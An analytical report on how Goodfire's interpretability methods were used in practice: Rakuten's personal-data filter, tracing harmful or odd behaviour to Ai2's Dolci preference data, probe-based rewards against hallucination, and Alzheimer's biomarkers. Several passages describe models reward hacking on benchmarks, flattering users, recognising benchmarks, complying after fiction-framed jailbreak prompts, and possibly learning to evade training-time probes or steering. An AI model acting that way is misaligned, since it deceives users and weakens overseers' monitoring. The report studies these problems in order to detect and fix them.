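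Rakuten and Goodfire began working together in 2024. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025 with Rakuten staff among its twelve authors, describes the resulting filter for personal data in messages. The filter had to be cheap to run, since it would check every message, and it had to miss as little personal data as possible. It also had to work in English and Japanese and judge each token separately, so that it could hide a name without hiding the rest of the sentence. Goodfire could not train the filter on real messages, because that would have meant training on customers' personal data, so it used messages written by a language model.

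### How the filter reads a message

The sidecar is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. Goodfire feeds it messages in chunks of at most 128 tokens, because activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can throw a probe off. For each token t in a chunk x, the software saves the activations at layer 12:

h = f⁽¹²⁾(x, t)

Here h is a list of 4,096 numbers. The plain activation probe passes that list straight to a classifier:

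p = clf(h)

The SAE probe adds a step:

z = TopK(W·h), then p = clf(z)

The SAE's encoder, W, turns the 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. TopK keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which makes the list sparse without the penalty standard SAEs use. Goodfire's variant picks the strongest features across the whole chunk, so some tokens keep more features than others. In both cases, p sorts the token into one of five classes: personal name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.

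Both classifiers use decision trees, unlike the shop's, which is a weighted sum. The SAE probe uses a random forest, which takes a majority vote of many trees. The activation probe uses XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire tried random forests, XGBoost and logistic regression on each kind of input and kept whichever worked best.

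In a simplified, made-up example, a user writes "Please call Mori today". Mori is a surname, but *mori* also means "forest" in Japanese. The sidecar computes only two numbers per token, and the SAE has three features, which respond to names, contact and time. For activations (a, b), the encoder computes (2a, 2b, −2a), and TopK keeps the four largest values across the message.

| Token | Activations h | Encoder output W·h | Features z after TopK |
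|---|---|---|---|
| Please | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2, −0.4) | (0, 0, 0) |
| call | (−0.1, 0.9) | (−0.2, 1.8, 0.2) | (0, 1.8, 0) |
| Mori | (1.0, 0.4) | (2.0, 0.8, −2.0) | (2.0, 0.8, 0) |
| today | (−0.8, 0.1) | (−1.6, 0.2, 1.6) | (0, 0, 1.6) |

One tree in the forest might check whether the name feature is above 1 and, if so, whether the contact feature is active. "Mori" passes both checks. If 94 of 100 trees vote for "personal name", that class gets a probability of 0.94 and the filter hides the word. The activation probe's trees would have to use the activations, 1.0 and 0.4, directly. That is easy in this small example, but real activations mix many concepts, and a pattern that holds in invented messages may not hold in real ones.

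### What the tests measured

Goodfire tested the probes on three sets of messages. One resembled the training data, another included synthetic messages written to look more like Rakuten's traffic, and the third came from real users. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data. SAE probes generalized to them considerably better than activation probes did. SAE probes also outperformed attention probes, a newer design that learns which tokens to weight most, even though Goodfire had tuned the attention probes extensively.

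Goodfire had not expected the SAE probes to perform better, given the earlier negative results on SAEs. It suggests several possible explanations. Its SAE had eight features for every activation, while most earlier ones had 32, and it classified single tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Llama 3.1 8B also does not officially support Japanese, and the invented messages may have differed more from the real ones than in any earlier test. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data, the SAE probes still generally performed better.

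Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, also attributes the result to the noisy data. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast interview with Latent Space, she said that probes on raw activations had often done better on other tasks, including ones where Goodfire had good datasets. A customer with a few thousand carefully labeled messages, like the kitchenware shop, should therefore probably start with a probe on raw activations.

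The best-known number from the project is an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data and write out its answer. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, but Rakuten doesn't. If 100 pieces of personal data pass through, a filter that catches 99 and raises seven false alarms scores 96%, and so does one that catches 93 and raises one false alarm, even though the second leaks seven times as much. Goodfire therefore compared its trained classifiers mainly on recall, the share of real items that a filter catches.

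The gap between 96% and 51% shows that the sidecar's activations hold information that a simple prompt fails to elicit. The gap is less useful for deciding whether a customer needs a probe, because a small model prompted to act as a judge is a weak baseline. Goodfire itself notes that companies generally need a large model for prompting to work well on this task.

Larger models did do it well, but GPT-5 Mini, which performed comparably to the probe, cost about ten times as much, and Claude Opus 4.1 cost about 500 times as much. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the customer story about the same project, puts the range at 15 to 500 times. The lower end is the fair comparison, because a buyer would have little reason to pay for Opus when GPT-5 Mini works about as well. These ratios reflect 2025 models and prices, so a company choosing a filter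 now would have to recalculate them.

### A smaller model did as well

Goodfire also tested a more demanding baseline, DeBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it. DeBERTa is considerably smaller than the sidecar. Goodfire fine-tuned it on synthetic data to label personal data directly, without studying its internals. It matched the SAE probe on one measure of recall and beat it on the other.

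DeBERTa and the SAE probe tied on exact match, which requires a filter to mark precisely the tokens that make up a name or address. DeBERTa led on partial match, which requires the filter to mark at least half of those tokens as any kind of personal data. If a filter marks four tokens of a six-token address, that counts only as a partial match. Every exact match is also a partial match, so DeBERTa's lead means that the SAE probe more often left most of an item unmarked. For a company trying to stop personal data from leaking, that is arguably a worse failure than marking an item imprecisely.

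The result runs against Goodfire's commercial interest, which makes it more believable. The post asks why anyone would then choose a probe and answers, "For some contexts, you shouldn't!" It then argues that probes are easier to extend. If Rakuten later wanted to catch passport numbers as well, it could train DeBERTa further, at the risk of making it worse at names and addresses, or run a second model alongside it. With a sidecar already in place, it could train one more small probe on activations it already computes, without changing how the existing probes behave.

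The sidecar's value depends on how many filters a company runs. If DeBERTa cost a tenth as much to run, a company would need more than ten separate DeBERTa models before the sidecar became cheaper. It might never need that many, because a single DeBERTa model handled all four kinds of personal data in Goodfire's test. The saving in training effort could matter more than the running cost, since each new DeBERTa model would need its own fine-tuning and testing, while probes, according to Goodfire, need little data.

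The other argument for an SAE probe is that engineers can inspect it. If its trees relied on a feature for complaints because the invented complaints in the training data happened to contain more names, an engineer could notice and correct the data. Goodfire found in early checks that the features its probe used were "very interpretable", but it left those results for later work. These checks were the closest the project came to producing a finding that Rakuten could have acted on.

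Goodfire compared the probes with other neural networks but not with simple rules. Email addresses and phone numbers follow regular formats, so a few lines of pattern-matching code would catch many of them with almost no computation. Names and Japanese addresses are harder. It would have been natural for Rakuten's engineers to try combining rules for the easy items with DeBERTa for the rest.

### Rakuten's own account

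Rakuten described its guardrails to an expert group on AI security at Japan's communications ministry in the same month that Goodfire published its post. *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (roughly, "On AI safety measures at the Rakuten Group"; Saito and Hirate, 2025) describes guardrails that check for personal data, harmful content and prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A monitoring platform called GenEYE records the guardrails' decisions.

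The slides confirm that Rakuten filters personal data, but they don't mention Goodfire or SAEs, so they don't confirm that it uses Goodfire's method. They do mention a patented method for masking personal details that customers type into Rakuten's mobile network assistant. The patent's application number dates from 2023, the year before Goodfire was founded. That assistant is separate from the general agent, so the two may use different filters. Even so, Rakuten was clearly working on the problem before it met Goodfire and would very probably have put some filter on its agent without Goodfire. Goodfire's published comparison does not include the patented method.

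Rakuten's review of its AI work in 2025 covers the agent's full launch that July. It names Anthropic and HP as companies whose products it used or worked with, but does not name Goodfire. The omission is weak evidence, since a company has little reason to publicize a filter that customers never notice. The best confirmation from Rakuten's side is the research post, which its staff signed and which states that the company deployed the SAE probes.

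The most recent public statement about whether the filter is still running appears to be from February 2026, when Deng told Latent Space that it was processing all of Rakuten's user queries every day. Goodfire was also in very early discussions with Rakuten and other companies about helping them train and customise models. Rakuten would probably not have been interested if it had found the filter useless, though Deng was speaking for Goodfire, the seller.

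The scale of the deployment is also uncertain. The "44M+ monthly users" in the title of Goodfire's customer story are the people in Japan who use Rakuten's services in a month. Nobody has published the number who use the agent, which may be far lower. The customer story lists Goodfire's Ember platform among "services provided" but gives no price, and neither account says outright that Rakuten paid.

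Rakuten adopted a tool rather than acting on a finding. It learned which of several filters worked best on its messages, but nothing specific about its agent or data that led it to change them. The case is therefore level 1 on the five-level scale, a demonstration on an open model, although unlike most demonstrations it involved a client and tests on real messages. The probe was clearly cheaper than LLM judges, but on Goodfire's own figures, a fine-tuned DeBERTa would have served Rakuten at least as well for the four kinds of data it wanted to catch.

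### Sieve

Goodfire's post cites one earlier case of SAEs beating ordinary probes, Tilde Research's Sieve, from December 2024. Sieve addresses the case where a developer wants a language model to write code without regular expressions (regexes), which are compact patterns for matching text. It uses SAE features to detect when the model is about to write a regex and to steer it away.

In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks attributes the SAE's success to the difficulty of collecting good examples for training an ordinary probe, and to steering with SAE features having fewer side effects than the baselines. The first reason surprised Marks, because collecting examples of regexes seemed tedious rather than fundamentally difficult. Marks tentatively guesses that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could have trained a probe that outperformed the SAE.

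Even more simply, a developer could use ordinary software to check each line the model writes and ask for another attempt when a line contains a regex. Each failed line takes extra computing time, so Sieve might still be the better choice where speed matters.

The steering result is more distinctive, and it contrasts with Goodfire's experience. Deng said on Latent Space that steering through Goodfire's first API had worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning. Sieve's task was easier in one respect, because it needed to steer the model only when the model was about to write a regex. Sieve belongs at level 1 because it is a comparison of methods. Goodfire cites it as evidence that SAEs help when data is scarce, not as an example of a product in use, and it is unclear whether any client adopted it.

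### When a probe is the cheaper monitor

Josh Engels, who is on Google DeepMind's interpretability team and helped test SAEs on 113 datasets, recommends using a language model for most classification tasks. He makes an exception when cost and speed matter and a probe can use the activations of the model already in use.

Rakuten's filter does not have that advantage because it has to clean a message before the main model receives it. It therefore needs a sidecar, which accounts for almost all of the computation. A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion multiplications per token. The SAE's encoder adds about 134 million (4,096 × 32,768), or less than 2%. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations needs only 4,096. Running such a probe on its own chatbot's activations would take the kitchenware shop about two million times less arithmetic per token than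 running a separate model of that size.

Researchers have measured savings of a similar size. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes that look for conversations in which someone could come to serious harm, and reports that they are about a million times more efficient than language models doing the same job. Like Rakuten's, these probes learned from synthetic data. According to the study's workshop abstract, they achieved an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world text, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

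The same researchers got better results by combining probes with a language model in a cascade than by using either alone. In a typical cascade, the probe screens every conversation and the language model checks only the suspicious ones. If the probe flags 2% of conversations, the customer saves 98% of the cost of running the language model on all of them. A customer who already uses an LLM judge could add a probe in front of it and keep the judge's accuracy on the hard cases, but conversations that the probe fails to flag never reach the judge. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly every real case, even if that produces many false alarms.

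A company that uses a closed model can't make these savings unless its supplier installs the probe. Otherwise, like Rakuten, it must pay for a second model, and a small fine-tuned classifier may be the better choice.

Engels lists some safety problems, such as deception, as another area where probes may do better than language models. Goodfire's reward-hacking probes are an attempt to monitor for cheating, which may be hard to spot in an agent's finished work. The natural baseline is a language model that reads the full record of what the agent did. If the monitor's alerts cluster on a few training tasks that reward cheating, a developer who fixes those tasks has acted on a finding.

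## Changes to training data and to models

A company that trains its own model has more ways to act on a finding than one that only filters a chatbot's messages. It can delete training examples, relabel them or change what training rewards. The most detailed public case concerns Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. In June 2026 Goodfire reported that some of Ai2's training data weakened its models' safeguards, and identified examples that did so.

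### Predicting what a dataset will teach

The dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Developers use such pairs late in training, once the model can follow instructions. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Nobody specifies what each pair is supposed to teach, so the model also learns whatever else the preferred responses have in common, such as greater length or more emojis.

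Developers usually discover these side effects by training the model and testing it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predict them from the model as it stands before DPO. Their main procedure, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, has six steps:

1. Run both responses in every pair through the model and use an SAE to record which features are active in each.
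2. Group features that tend to be active together, such as several features for different ways of refusing.
3. Group the pairs by what their responses are about, ignoring which response was preferred.
4. Score each pair on each group of features. A feature counts +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the group.
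5. Subtract the average score in the rest of the dataset from the average among pairs on one subject.
6. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and discard any result whose sign changes.

Suppose the refusal group has four features, and the prompt in one pair is a request for a story about a crime. The preferred response is the story and the rejected one is a refusal. If three refusal features are active only in the rejected response and the fourth is active in both, the pair scores (−1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.75. If pairs with crime story requests average −0.6 and the rest of the dataset averages 0.1, the difference is −0.7, so DPO should make the model refuse such requests less often. Step 5 is needed because preferred responses may activate more features of every kind just because they are longer.

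To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its responses before and after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts the model's responses to one kind of prompt, explained 58%. Those kinds of prompt often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

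The 90% figure mostly shows that the method can predict its own later readings, because the test prompts came from Dolci and the researchers also measured the outcome with SAE features. In a separate test, Goodfire planted a fault that it could check directly, altering the data for 5% of prompts so that responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the method found the fault and that the researchers removed it.

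Goodfire argues that a language model reading the same dataset would have to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas an SAE measures this directly. This claim is plausible, but the announcement gives no figures comparing the two methods. *Where do LLM values come from*, a parallel study of Olmo by outside researchers, calls Goodfire's method a good example of predicting the effects of this stage of training.

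### Tracing harmful answers to training pairs

DPO on Dolci improved models' general abilities but made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern in Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so a developer who tracked only total refusals might have thought the training had worked well.

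Many of the pairs responsible contain prompts that use fiction as an excuse. One prompt describes a world called Cyberia, where ethics do not apply, and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. In one test, a user asked about illegally converting a handgun to automatic fire and presented the question as research for a thriller. The model refused before DPO but tried to help after training on such pairs.

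Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop the model from learning this. The simplest was to filter out the offending pairs. Another, reward shaping, leaves the pairs in place but changes how much they count. In theory, the best possible result of preference training is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward that the preference data implies, and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Reward shaping replaces r with

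r′ = r − λ·s,

where s measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In an invented example with β = 1, a model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time before training. The data gives compliance a reward of 2 and refusal a reward of 0, so training multiplies the odds of compliance by e², or about 7.4, and the model then complies 45% of the time. If s is 1.5 for compliance and 0 for refusal, a penalty with λ = 1 lowers this to 15%, and λ = 2 lowers it to 4%. Reward shaping can therefore push compliance below its original rate, while filtering out the data can only prevent the increase.

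This fits the researchers' finding that reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. They also tried inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompt so that the model associates the behaviour with that instruction. It did not consistently improve safety, and they dropped it from those tests.

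The clearest figures for repairing a dataset come from earlier work on OLMo 2 7B, part of Ai2's previous generation of models. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) starts from a known fault in the model, which refused harmful requests on their own but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers took 150 such prompts, subtracted the activations for a refusal from those for a compliant answer, and averaged the differences to get a single direction. They then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched that direction.

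Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. The researchers achieved the largest reduction, 84%, with a cruder method, removing the data from the worst four of the twenty language models that had written the dataset's responses. A developer might have found those four without a probe by checking which models complied most often with harmful requests.

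Goodfire compared the probe with two alternatives. GPT-5-mini scored how much more toxic each preferred response was than the rejected one, and a gradient-based method estimated how much each pair influenced training. The probe gave the largest reduction overall, but both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the full dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for GPT-5-mini. A developer who can afford to retrain a language model can probably afford $500, so accuracy is a better reason than cost to choose the probe.

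Tracing may work unusually well for refusals. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several methods, including variants of Goodfire's, on 25,000 examples from an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training. Many broad habits, with refusal the main exception, came back even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples, which suggests that no small set of examples had taught them.

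### The fish stories

Predictive data debugging also found behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for, which is a stronger argument for it than finding harmful answers, since a developer would normally test for those anyway. One group of Dolci prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred responses described the scene vividly, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

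The method also showed that DPO had trained the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although results on general tests of flattery hardly changed. On sensitive topics, the model began to offer many more links to outside help, almost all of them invented. It also learned to recognise which benchmark a test question came from, which makes later test results less trustworthy.

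These faults were harder to fix than to find. Bhalla and colleagues reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was only partial. For the fish stories, they searched the dataset for telltale words and removed the matching pairs, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They later found a much larger set of similar stories in the data for an earlier stage of training, so the model had probably acquired the tendency before DPO began.

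The text search could remove the fish stories only because the researchers already knew about them. A fair baseline would have to discover them first. For example, a developer could use a language model to describe every pair, then group the descriptions by subject. This would not be expensive, since GPT-5-mini scored all 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs for $500, and a group of stories about dead fish would be easy to notice. It is less clear whether the same approach would reveal something as subtle as the physics flattery.

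### What Ai2 did with the findings

Ai2 published its own account in September 2026. It describes both the weakened safeguards and the fish stories without disputing either. But it is mainly about what Ai2's openness made possible, and it reads like a customer story about Goodfire's use of Ai2's free materials. Ai2 explains that Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, the partly trained models and the training recipes, and quotes two Goodfire researchers on how useful these were.

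The account reports no payment in either direction and no change to Dolci or to a later Olmo model. Ai2 may have good reasons to leave Dolci alone, since other researchers use it to reproduce Olmo 3 and editing it would make their results harder to compare. Ai2 could instead use the findings when it builds its next dataset. The OLMo 2 study appeared after Olmo 3, so the similar fault in Dolci is not a sign that Ai2 ignored a warning.

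The case reaches level 2 at most on the five-level scale, because Ai2 learned something specific about its own data. It reaches that level only if Ai2 counts as a client, and there is no evidence that it was one. Goodfire retrained models to test its findings, but level 3 requires the client to run the test. Dolci is public, so any other developer who trains on it could also remove the pairs. Goodfire has published an online explorer that shows which concepts the preferred responses favour.

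### Rewarding a model with its own probes

A developer can also use interpretability to produce the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. Reinforcement learning works best when scoring takes few resources. Software can check a sum with almost no computing, but checking a biography for false statements takes a person or a language model with web search, and training requires a huge number of checks.

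Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this checking with probes. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, searched the web to check the claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's judgements. One finds factual claims, another estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two grade retractions and corrections.

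During training, Gemma writes an answer and the first two probes flag a claim that is probably false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects the claim, and writes the new text. The appropriate grading probe estimates how likely the change is to have solved the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by the readability and relevance scores that the original Gemma assigns. Training then makes high-reward changes more likely. In one example, Gemma wrote that Grace Kelly had staged plays at her family's estate, "Kylemore Manor", then interrupted itself to write that there was no such estate.

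Goodfire's headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that depends on running the probes whenever the model is in use.

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes and corrections | 31% |
| Trained model with probes and corrections | 57% |
| Same, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction | 58% |

A customer who only downloaded a more truthful model would get the 10%. One who ran the probes could get 31% without training anything. Training adds about 26 percentage points to that, but users would have to accept answers interrupted by corrections. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false.

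The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so its gain in accuracy did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers. If Gemini wrongly marked some kinds of false claim as true, the probes would have learned the same mistake and the evaluation would not have detected it.

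Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,818 for the probes. Goodfire bases its claim that its method is about 90 times cheaper per correction on this comparison. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's accompanying announcement, puts the cost of the probes at roughly $2,500 for the whole run of about 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's higher figure for fewer steps. The probes are far cheaper on either figure, but few developers would have paid to check every claim with Gemini.

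A cheaper alternative is to let Gemma grade its own corrections. The researchers had the original Gemma write 256 corrections for each error, then selected among them using either the probes or Gemma's own grades. Corrections selected with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. A small language model fine-tuned on Gemini's labels would be harder for the probes to beat, as DeBERTa was in the Rakuten tests.

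This is a level 1 result, a demonstration on an open model. Goodfire lists interpretable training among its services for customers but has not named a client whose model it trained with probe rewards.

### Can a probe survive being a reward?

A model trained using a probe might learn to evade it in two ways. It might change its activations so that the probe no longer detects the problem, even though the behaviour remains. Or it might find answers that the probe wrongly rates highly, without changing its activations.

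The frozen copy that McGrath relies on guards against the first danger, because the model in training can improve its score only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They used the grading probes to choose among corrections, reading activations from the original model in one test and from the trained model in the other. The success rate was essentially the same, although they compared only one training run. Goodfire concludes that a model can change its behaviour far more easily than its representations.

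A frozen copy does not prevent the second danger. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could classify the model's solutions as correct or incorrect almost perfectly, but when they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The model was much smaller than Gemma, and they argue that whether such a probe is safe to use depends on how the training is designed.

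*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes an attempt to use SAE features as feedback for a robot control model without training the model. The features tracked the stages of a task and seemed to be associated with success. The researchers could easily select actions that scored much higher on these features, but the robot did not succeed more often. Using a frozen model would not have helped, because the model had not changed.

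Goodfire has better evidence on this point than either of those studies, because Gemini evaluated the corrected text directly and found fewer errors. This means the model was not just learning to evade the probes, at least over 360 training steps, though longer training would give it more opportunities to do so.

Some of the evidence for the objection comes from Goodfire. In the Dolci experiments, Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model towards them during training. Afterwards, steering in the same direction had less effect. Computing a new direction from the trained model helped only partly. They suggest that training gave the model an incentive to counteract the intervention. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to reduce how much the model learned from them, did less damage.

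Customers can avoid the problem by keeping some probes out of training, as Prasad and colleagues did with the two that detect false claims, which never contributed to the reward. They can also use a probe's alerts only to repair training tasks, as with the reward-hacking probes. Goodfire found that three open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts at common benchmarks, but in September 2026 it was still researching whether pausing suspicious runs or fixing the tasks would reduce cheating.

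### Silico and its users

Goodfire introduced Silico in April 2026 to let customers do this kind of work on their own models. Silico's research agent can spread experiments across several computers, according to AI Engineer, and Goodfire has built its data debugging tools into the platform. The product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, also describes a "health check" for problems such as undertraining and layers where a model loses information.

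The product page describes what a customer could do with Silico, but no named user on the page reports changing a model or dataset because of it. Customers may have made such changes without publishing them.

The closest thing to a client case is the robotics model mentioned earlier. Goodfire's *Robotics & Vision* adds that the model lost information roughly midway through its layers and did not use many of the earlier video frames. Goodfire "proposed targeted corrections without full retraining", but does not report that the team adopted them. The team could have found the unused frames more simply by blanking them out and checking whether the robot performed worse, though that test would not have shown where in the model information was lost.

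Goodfire also examined EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, and found that signals from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) had leaked into the training pipeline. The developers wanted the model to learn from the moving image, but it could have learned to read the ECG instead. Goodfire reports that it caught the leak, but not whether anyone cleaned the data and retrained the model.

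## Scientific models: from a finding to an experiment or a product

Goodfire examined the heart ultrasound model for flaws. When a scientific model works well, its owner may instead want to know what it has learned that scientists have missed. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam called this knowledge extraction, as opposed to debugging. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, but a model trained on DNA could learn a pattern that nobody has described.

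Interpretability can show which pattern a model uses, but the customer needs an experiment to find out whether that pattern reflects nature or a quirk of the data. The most detailed public case concerns a blood test for Alzheimer's disease.

### What Pleiades uses to detect Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, a company founded in 2022, wants to diagnose brain diseases from blood. Dying cells, including brain cells, release short pieces of DNA into the bloodstream. Many of these fragments carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so a lab can estimate from a blood sample which types of cell have been dying.

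Pleiades is a scientific foundation model, meaning a large model trained on scientific data that researchers can adapt to many tasks. It has 7 billion parameters, and Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data, where each token is either one letter of DNA or a methyl tag. To detect Alzheimer's, the company added a classifier that combines Pleiades' activations for many DNA fragments into a summary of each region of the genome, then combines those summaries into one prediction per person. It trained the classifier on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had Alzheimer's, and the patients and healthy people were similar in age and sex.

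Prima Mente could not tell which signals its model, Pleiades, was using. It runs its own laboratory but had limited time to test thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), according to Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. It also wanted ideas for drugs and for improving the model. Goodfire embedded researchers in the team after Prima Mente finished training Pleiades.

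The two companies reported the results in January 2026 in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The researchers first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer, which the disease classifier uses. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well.

To find out which of these signals the classifier used, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. In its common form,

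contribution ≈ f · ∂s/∂f,

where f is the feature's value and s is the classifier's score. If a feature has a value of 2, and raising it by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.03, its contribution is about 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

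The length of a DNA fragment can reflect how the DNA was packed inside the cell. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it up when the cell dies. The stretch around one spool is 147 letters long, or 167 with the piece that links it to the next, so many fragments are close to 167 letters. Shorter fragments may mean that something has disturbed the packing. When the researchers plotted Pleiades' activations, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve whose curvature changed near certain lengths. These changes are hard to interpret because Goodfire describes 167 letters as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another.

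### A test on 25 people

If Pleiades was mainly using fragment length, a much simpler classifier should be able to do the same job. The researchers took seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave them 2,478 candidate measures, about 30 for every person in the study. With so many measures, some would separate patients from healthy people by chance.

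The researchers therefore drew 100 random samples from the 81 people, in which some people appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept the 11 measures that their selection procedure picked in at least 90 of the samples, and combined them by logistic regression. But all 100 samples came from the same 81 people, so a measure could also have been picked because of a coincidence across the whole group, which only a test on new people could reveal.

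They ran that test on 25 people from OPTIMA, another Oxford study of memory and ageing. They also used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Signals used | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
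| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Prima Mente's original classifier, which used the whole Pleiades model, had an AUROC of about 0.82, according to the newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*. The eleven measures therefore seem to recover most of the 7-billion-parameter model's performance, though the comparison is rough unless both classifiers were tested on the same people.

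The intervals are wide because they are based on only 25 people. AUROC is the share of pairs of one patient and one healthy person in which the patient gets the higher score. If the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 healthy people, there would be 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ordered about 122 of them correctly. If one patient dropped from the highest score to the lowest, 13 more pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would fall to about 0.70. The true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56, which is little better than chance, to 0.95, which would be excellent.

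The intervals for length and methylation also overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. The overlap doesn't show that the two signals are equally good, especially as both classifiers scored the same 25 people. An interval for the difference would compare them directly, but Goodfire does not report one. With so few people, the rise from 0.78 to 0.84 is too small to establish that the other signals improve on length alone.

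The classifier that used all three signals scored 0.51, which is chance, on people with Parkinson's disease. This makes it less likely that the classifier just responds to any disease that kills brain cells.

On its life sciences page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research post describes it more cautiously, as an early proof of concept. The result comes from 106 people, all in Oxford studies, so it justifies a larger study but is not yet a biomarker that a doctor could use.

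### Disease or sample handling

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict Alzheimer's because of the disease or because of how the data was collected. If a blood sample stands too long before a lab processes it, white blood cells burst and add their own DNA, while enzymes keep cutting the DNA already there. If a memory clinic's samples took longer to reach the lab than those from healthy volunteers, a classifier could learn to detect the delay and appear to detect Alzheimer's.

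The researchers guarded against part of this problem by replacing each measurement with its rank among all the regions in the same person. For example, three regions might have average fragment lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters. If handling adds five letters to each average, the ranks stay the same, and so does the classifier's input. But if burst white blood cells add long fragments mainly to the first region, its average might rise from 160 to 172, which would move it from the lowest rank to the highest. This kind of distortion matters because some of the regions that the classifier uses are associated with immune cells.

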